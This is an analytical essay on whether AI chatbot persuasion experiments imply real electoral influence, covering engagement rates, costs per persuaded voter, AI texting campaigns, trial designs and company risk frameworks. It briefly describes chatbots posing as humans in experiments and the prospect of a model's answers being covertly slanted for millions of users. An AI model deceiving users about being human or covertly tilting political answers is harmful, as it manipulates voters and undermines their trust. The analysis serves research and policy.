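For a campaign that has to start the conversation, the effects would probably matter much less than the experiments suggest, because hardly anyone replies. When political groups used AI to text voters in 2026, they reported that about one person in a hundred got into a conversation. The effects could matter more where people already choose to talk to chatbots, but the persuasion experiments provide less evidence about those conversations.

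### From the experiment to the electorate

A rough estimate of real-world impact multiplies five numbers:

*people contacted × share who engage × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts × share that turns into action*

An estimate of a chatbot's effect outside a paid survey multiplies factors such as the share of people who engage with it, the effect per conversation and how long that effect lasts. It then subtracts what other persuasion would have achieved anyway. If any one factor is very small, the product is small too, however persuasive the chatbot is. Experiments measure the effect per conversation and sometimes how long it lasts, but researchers pay participants, which pushes the share who engage close to 100%.

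The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that to be persuaded, a person must first receive a message, which means coming across it and taking it in, and then accept it. People who follow politics closely receive more messages but are better at resisting the ones they disagree with. People who ignore politics may be easier to persuade, but they are less likely to answer a campaign's text, whereas a paid survey puts them in front of the chatbot.

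The last step in the chain assumes that people act because their opinions have changed, which doesn't fit mobilization. In the petition experiments, the extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed. An estimate for that kind of campaign should therefore use the effect on action directly instead of inferring it from attitude change.

### What it costs to persuade a voter

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to estimate the cost of both of Zaller's steps. They began with a survey experiment on whether undocumented immigrants should qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition. Some of the 5,198 participants discussed the issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. On a five-point scale averaged over three questions, the chatbot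 raised support by 0.363 points and the video by 0.349. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.206 and 0.196. In a second experiment, on three issues, a newer Claude model was no more persuasive than real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds.

Chen and colleagues based their cost estimate on the share of people who supported the tuition policy. Both the chatbot and the video raised that share by about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 points after five weeks. A "persuaded voter" in this study is therefore someone who backs a tuition policy in a follow-up survey, which is very different from someone who changes their vote.

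The researchers then bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat with an AI, at first without pay and later for $1. They also calculated what the same conversation would cost on Prolific.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect (people per 100) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through an unpaid Meta ad | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
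| Chatbot, through a Meta ad offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The last column is the cost divided by the effect, so $3.68 divided by 0.05 gives $74. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* that the range for chatbots is $48 to $75 in the version published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* in 2026.

The chatbots' cost advantage depends almost entirely on the assumption that ads lose far more of their effect outside a survey than chatbots do. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the video ad's effect would survive when nobody tells viewers to pay attention. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. The team assumed that ads would keep 1% of their effect and chatbots 100%. They acknowledge that this may favor the chatbots, but it matters more than a reader would guess from the abstract.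 At 14%, an ad would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Chatbots are cheaper only if ads keep less than about 2% of their effect.

Someone who chooses to chat probably pays more attention than someone waiting for a YouTube video to start, so it makes sense to discount the ads' effect more, but a hundredfold difference seems too large. The ad price of $50 per thousand views, which comes from campaign practitioners, is also high. Google's own figures run from $2.70 to $8.10, which would lower the cost per persuaded voter to between $5 and $16 even with the 1% assumption. Using the 5-in-100 effect favors the ads, though, because it comes from a three-minute video and most ads are much shorter.

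Chatbots were also harder to scale. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad offering $1, only 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the US, so a campaign that talked to all of them would persuade only about 5,500 voters. YouTube estimated that a month of ads could reach 42 million viewers. Those ads would persuade 21,000 voters under the 1% assumption and nearly 300,000 under the 14% assumption.

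Newer models have become more persuasive than ads. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), four models from 2025 raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 people per 100, compared with 13.5 for a campaign ad. On the minimum wage the figures were 13.6 and 5.9, although the ad's figure was an adjusted estimate from the earlier study. These immediate effects make chatbots roughly 1.5 to 2.3 times as persuasive as an ad, but in the earlier cost estimates a conversation cost about 50 to 75 times as much as an ad view.

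### AI texting in the 2026 campaigns

Campaigns can also reach people by text message. Javaid (2026) reported for NPR, in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, that a person usually writes the first message and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Convos, which sells this service, said it had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and had reached about half of its target of 100 for 2026. Another company, Vector Political, reported 2.5 million texts and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every hundred texts. It also said that 5% to 10% of people respond, so many replies presumably don't become conversations.

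Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts used Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided, on behalf of the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. According to the group's figures in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded. Deseret News (2026) reported that this took less than three weeks. Taylor won easily, but the win isn't evidence that the AI helped, because there was no comparison group of similar voters who got no texts.

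Suppose a campaign texts a million people and 2% of them have a real conversation, about twice the Wisconsin rate. If each conversation has the effect that Chen and colleagues measured after five weeks, the campaign produces 1,000 lasting changes of opinion, compared with about 500 at the Wisconsin rate. A more generous calculation starts from the immediate effect of 13 in 100 and assumes that 57% of it lasts, as it did on the average of the three questions. That gives about 1,475 lasting changes at the 2% rate. Nobody knows how many of these people would vote differently.

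Even these numbers may be too high, because conversations by text are shorter. Convos advises campaigns to have their bots write a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question. In the comparison with elite debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested AI models that had to write short messages at human speed. The models normally wrote about 294 words at a time and moved attitudes by about 14 points. When they were limited to around 55 words per message and delayed by a minute and a half, the effect fell by about 4 points and they did no better than the debaters. A texting bot can reply faster than that, but limiting it to one sentence at a time removes much of what made AI more persuasive than people.

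### How a campaign could find out

Public records show whether a person voted, but not who they voted for. To study vote choice, researchers could send the texts to whole precincts chosen at random and compare their published vote totals with those of other precincts, but the trial would need many precincts.

Researchers could measure the effect on turnout by texting a random half of the voters on a list and comparing the two halves, but low reply rates would make the effect hard to detect. If conversations raised turnout by 5 percentage points among the 1% who replied, turnout in the whole texted group would rise by only 0.05 points. Even a trial with all 1.1 million of the Wisconsin voters would have a margin of error of about 0.2 points. Comparing only those who replied to people who got no text would be misleading, because people who answer political texts are probably more likely to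 vote anyway.

Researchers who study canvassing have a better method. They wait until someone answers the door before randomly assigning them to a political conversation or an unrelated one. The AI could do the same with people who text back. Splitting the 10,000 Wisconsin repliers this way would have given a margin of error of about 2 points, small enough to detect a 5-point effect. The campaign would have had to give up half of its persuasive conversations, which may be why campaigns aren't eager to try it.

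Older methods give some idea of what to expect. Vote Forward, whose volunteers write letters to voters, estimated in its *2025 Results* that letters before Pennsylvania's Supreme Court election raised turnout by 0.3 to 0.5 points. In its earlier trial, *Wisconsin Supreme Court 2023*, one kind of letter added 0.6 points and the other 0.1, too small to interpret. At the Pennsylvania rate, a million letters would bring out 3,000 to 5,000 extra voters. A million texts with a 2% engagement rate would match that only if the conversations raised turnout by 15 to 25 points among the people who had them, unless the first text itself raised turnout.

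Some experiments have tested chatbots that inform voters without trying to persuade them. Ash, Galletta and Opocher found that BallotBot, a chatbot about ballot measures, improved accuracy on in-depth questions by 18% compared with the ordinary voter guide. After election day, they asked participants whether they had voted. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a trial with 2,474 voters in California and Texas in which people who used an AI guide reported a stronger intention to vote. Self-reported voting and stated intentions are both weaker evidence than voting records.

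### Reach and reluctance

The strongest reason to think people overestimate the danger is that reach varies more than persuasiveness. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, points out that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, whereas the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times more persuasive than average. A message that is twice as persuasive but reaches a tenth as many people has a fifth of the impact. The experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, which Tappin also worked on, are consistent with this argument. Right after the conversation, AI's average effect on attitudes was less than twice the human persuaders', and its effect on donations was about three times the canvassers'.

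In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect that most people will keep consuming little political news even if they use AI a lot, and that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits. This is a forecast, but the reply rates from AI texting are consistent with it.

People may also resent being approached by a machine. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) object that most experiments force exposure on participants and don't measure whether people accept this kind of campaigning. They asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to imagine a campaign contacting them, through either a human or an AI chatbot, about an issue they cared about. People rated the AI version about 0.6 points less acceptable on a 7-point scale. They also thought worse of the organization behind it and said they would be more inclined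 to avoid the campaign in future.

Oddly, respondents were no less willing to take part when the campaigner was an AI. Their average willingness was 3.6 in the US and 3.8 in the UK, close to the middle of the scale, though in real campaigns about one person in a hundred ends up in a conversation. The two measures are too different to compare directly, but they are a reminder that studies of how people would react to AI campaigning also have an attitude–behavior gap, so the anger people report may not change what they do.

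Disclosure rules seem more likely to affect whether people reply than whether they are persuaded. Javaid reported that California and North Dakota require campaigns to tell recipients in the first message that they are dealing with a virtual assistant. In the tuition experiment, Chen and colleagues had some chatbots pose as humans and others identify themselves as AI, and found no difference in their effects on attitudes. Participants had already agreed to the conversation, so the experiment couldn't measure how many people would have ignored the chatbot.

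### When people start the conversation

Engagement is mostly not a problem when people seek out the chatbot themselves. Surveys cited by Stanford Impact Labs find that 10% to 15% of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections, which would be about 26 to 39 million adults. By comparison, Chen and colleagues estimated that their $1 ad would start 1.1 million conversations if half of all American adults saw it.

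Most of these people are asking for information from a product that nobody has told to persuade them. The danger is that a company, or anyone who gained control of its model, could tilt the answers slightly for millions of users. If this caused a lasting shift in a hypothetical 1% of 26 million users, that would be 260,000 people, far more than any of the texting estimates above. The persuasion experiments had chatbots argue openly for one side of an assigned issue. A subtle slant in answers to people's own questions might have a much smaller effect, or a larger one if users trust the source.

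Walter Quattrociocchi, a professor at Sapienza University of Rome, argued in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* that the experiments probably underestimate the real effects, because they test one brief conversation, while people encounter AI continuously. This is plausible, but it assumes that effects add up with repeated exposure, which the existing follow-ups don't test.

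Attitude surveys can also miss mobilization. If the 20,000 conversations in the texting illustration worked as well as those in the second petition experiment, they would produce about 3,900 extra signatures, nearly four times the number of lasting opinion changes. People who answer a text from a campaign they like may be the ones a chatbot can get to act, although signing a petition is much easier than voting.

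Falling AI prices save little when most of the money goes on reaching people. Of the $3.68 that Chen and colleagues spent per conversation, about 5 cents went on running the model and the rest on finding someone to talk to, so even free AI would have cut the total by less than 2%. Cheap models help more where a campaign already has people's attention and needs to answer them, because they replace staff or volunteers.

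### What would have happened anyway

The real-world effect of AI persuasion depends on what the AI replaces. If a campaign swaps human texters for AI and has the same number of conversations, it gains only the difference between their effects. Based on the immediate effects in the experiments with human persuaders, that would be 5.6 points per conversation. If the AI talks to people whom nobody would otherwise have contacted, the campaign gains the AI's full effect of 12.9 points.

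Opponents can also use chatbots. If both campaigns send equally persuasive ones to the same voters, much of the effect may cancel out, as it often does with advertising. A campaign is most likely to gain an advantage when only it has the technology, or when the race gets so little attention that no other campaign uses chatbots.

Hackenburg and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the quality of information. A chatbot that gets some facts wrong could still leave voters better informed if it replaces a misleading leaflet, but worse informed if it replaces a good newspaper. They call for research on whom AI persuasion reaches and what it replaces, which is needed to estimate its effect on society from the effect of a single conversation.

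### Persuasion in AI companies' risk frameworks

AI companies have drawn different conclusions about how to treat this risk. Google DeepMind has added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy it uses to identify dangerous capabilities. King (2026) explains in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behavior through direct conversations, in ways that could lead to severe harm. DeepMind bases its tests on experiments like those with petitions, investments and supplements, and cautions that behavior in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behavior elsewhere.

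OpenAI used to track persuasion as a risk under its Preparedness Framework. In 2024 it rated the persuasion risk of its o1 model as medium, based mainly on how persuasive people judged the model's messages to be. Chen and colleagues criticized this because such judgments rarely match a message's effect on attitudes, let alone on actions. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle the risk in other ways, including limits on using its products for political campaigning.

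Neither approach establishes how many people a persuasive model would reach. A company can measure the effect of a conversation before it releases a model, but reach depends on who uses the model and for what. After release, the company is better placed than outside researchers to find out, because it can count how many of its users talk about elections and see whether a customer is running a campaign bot.
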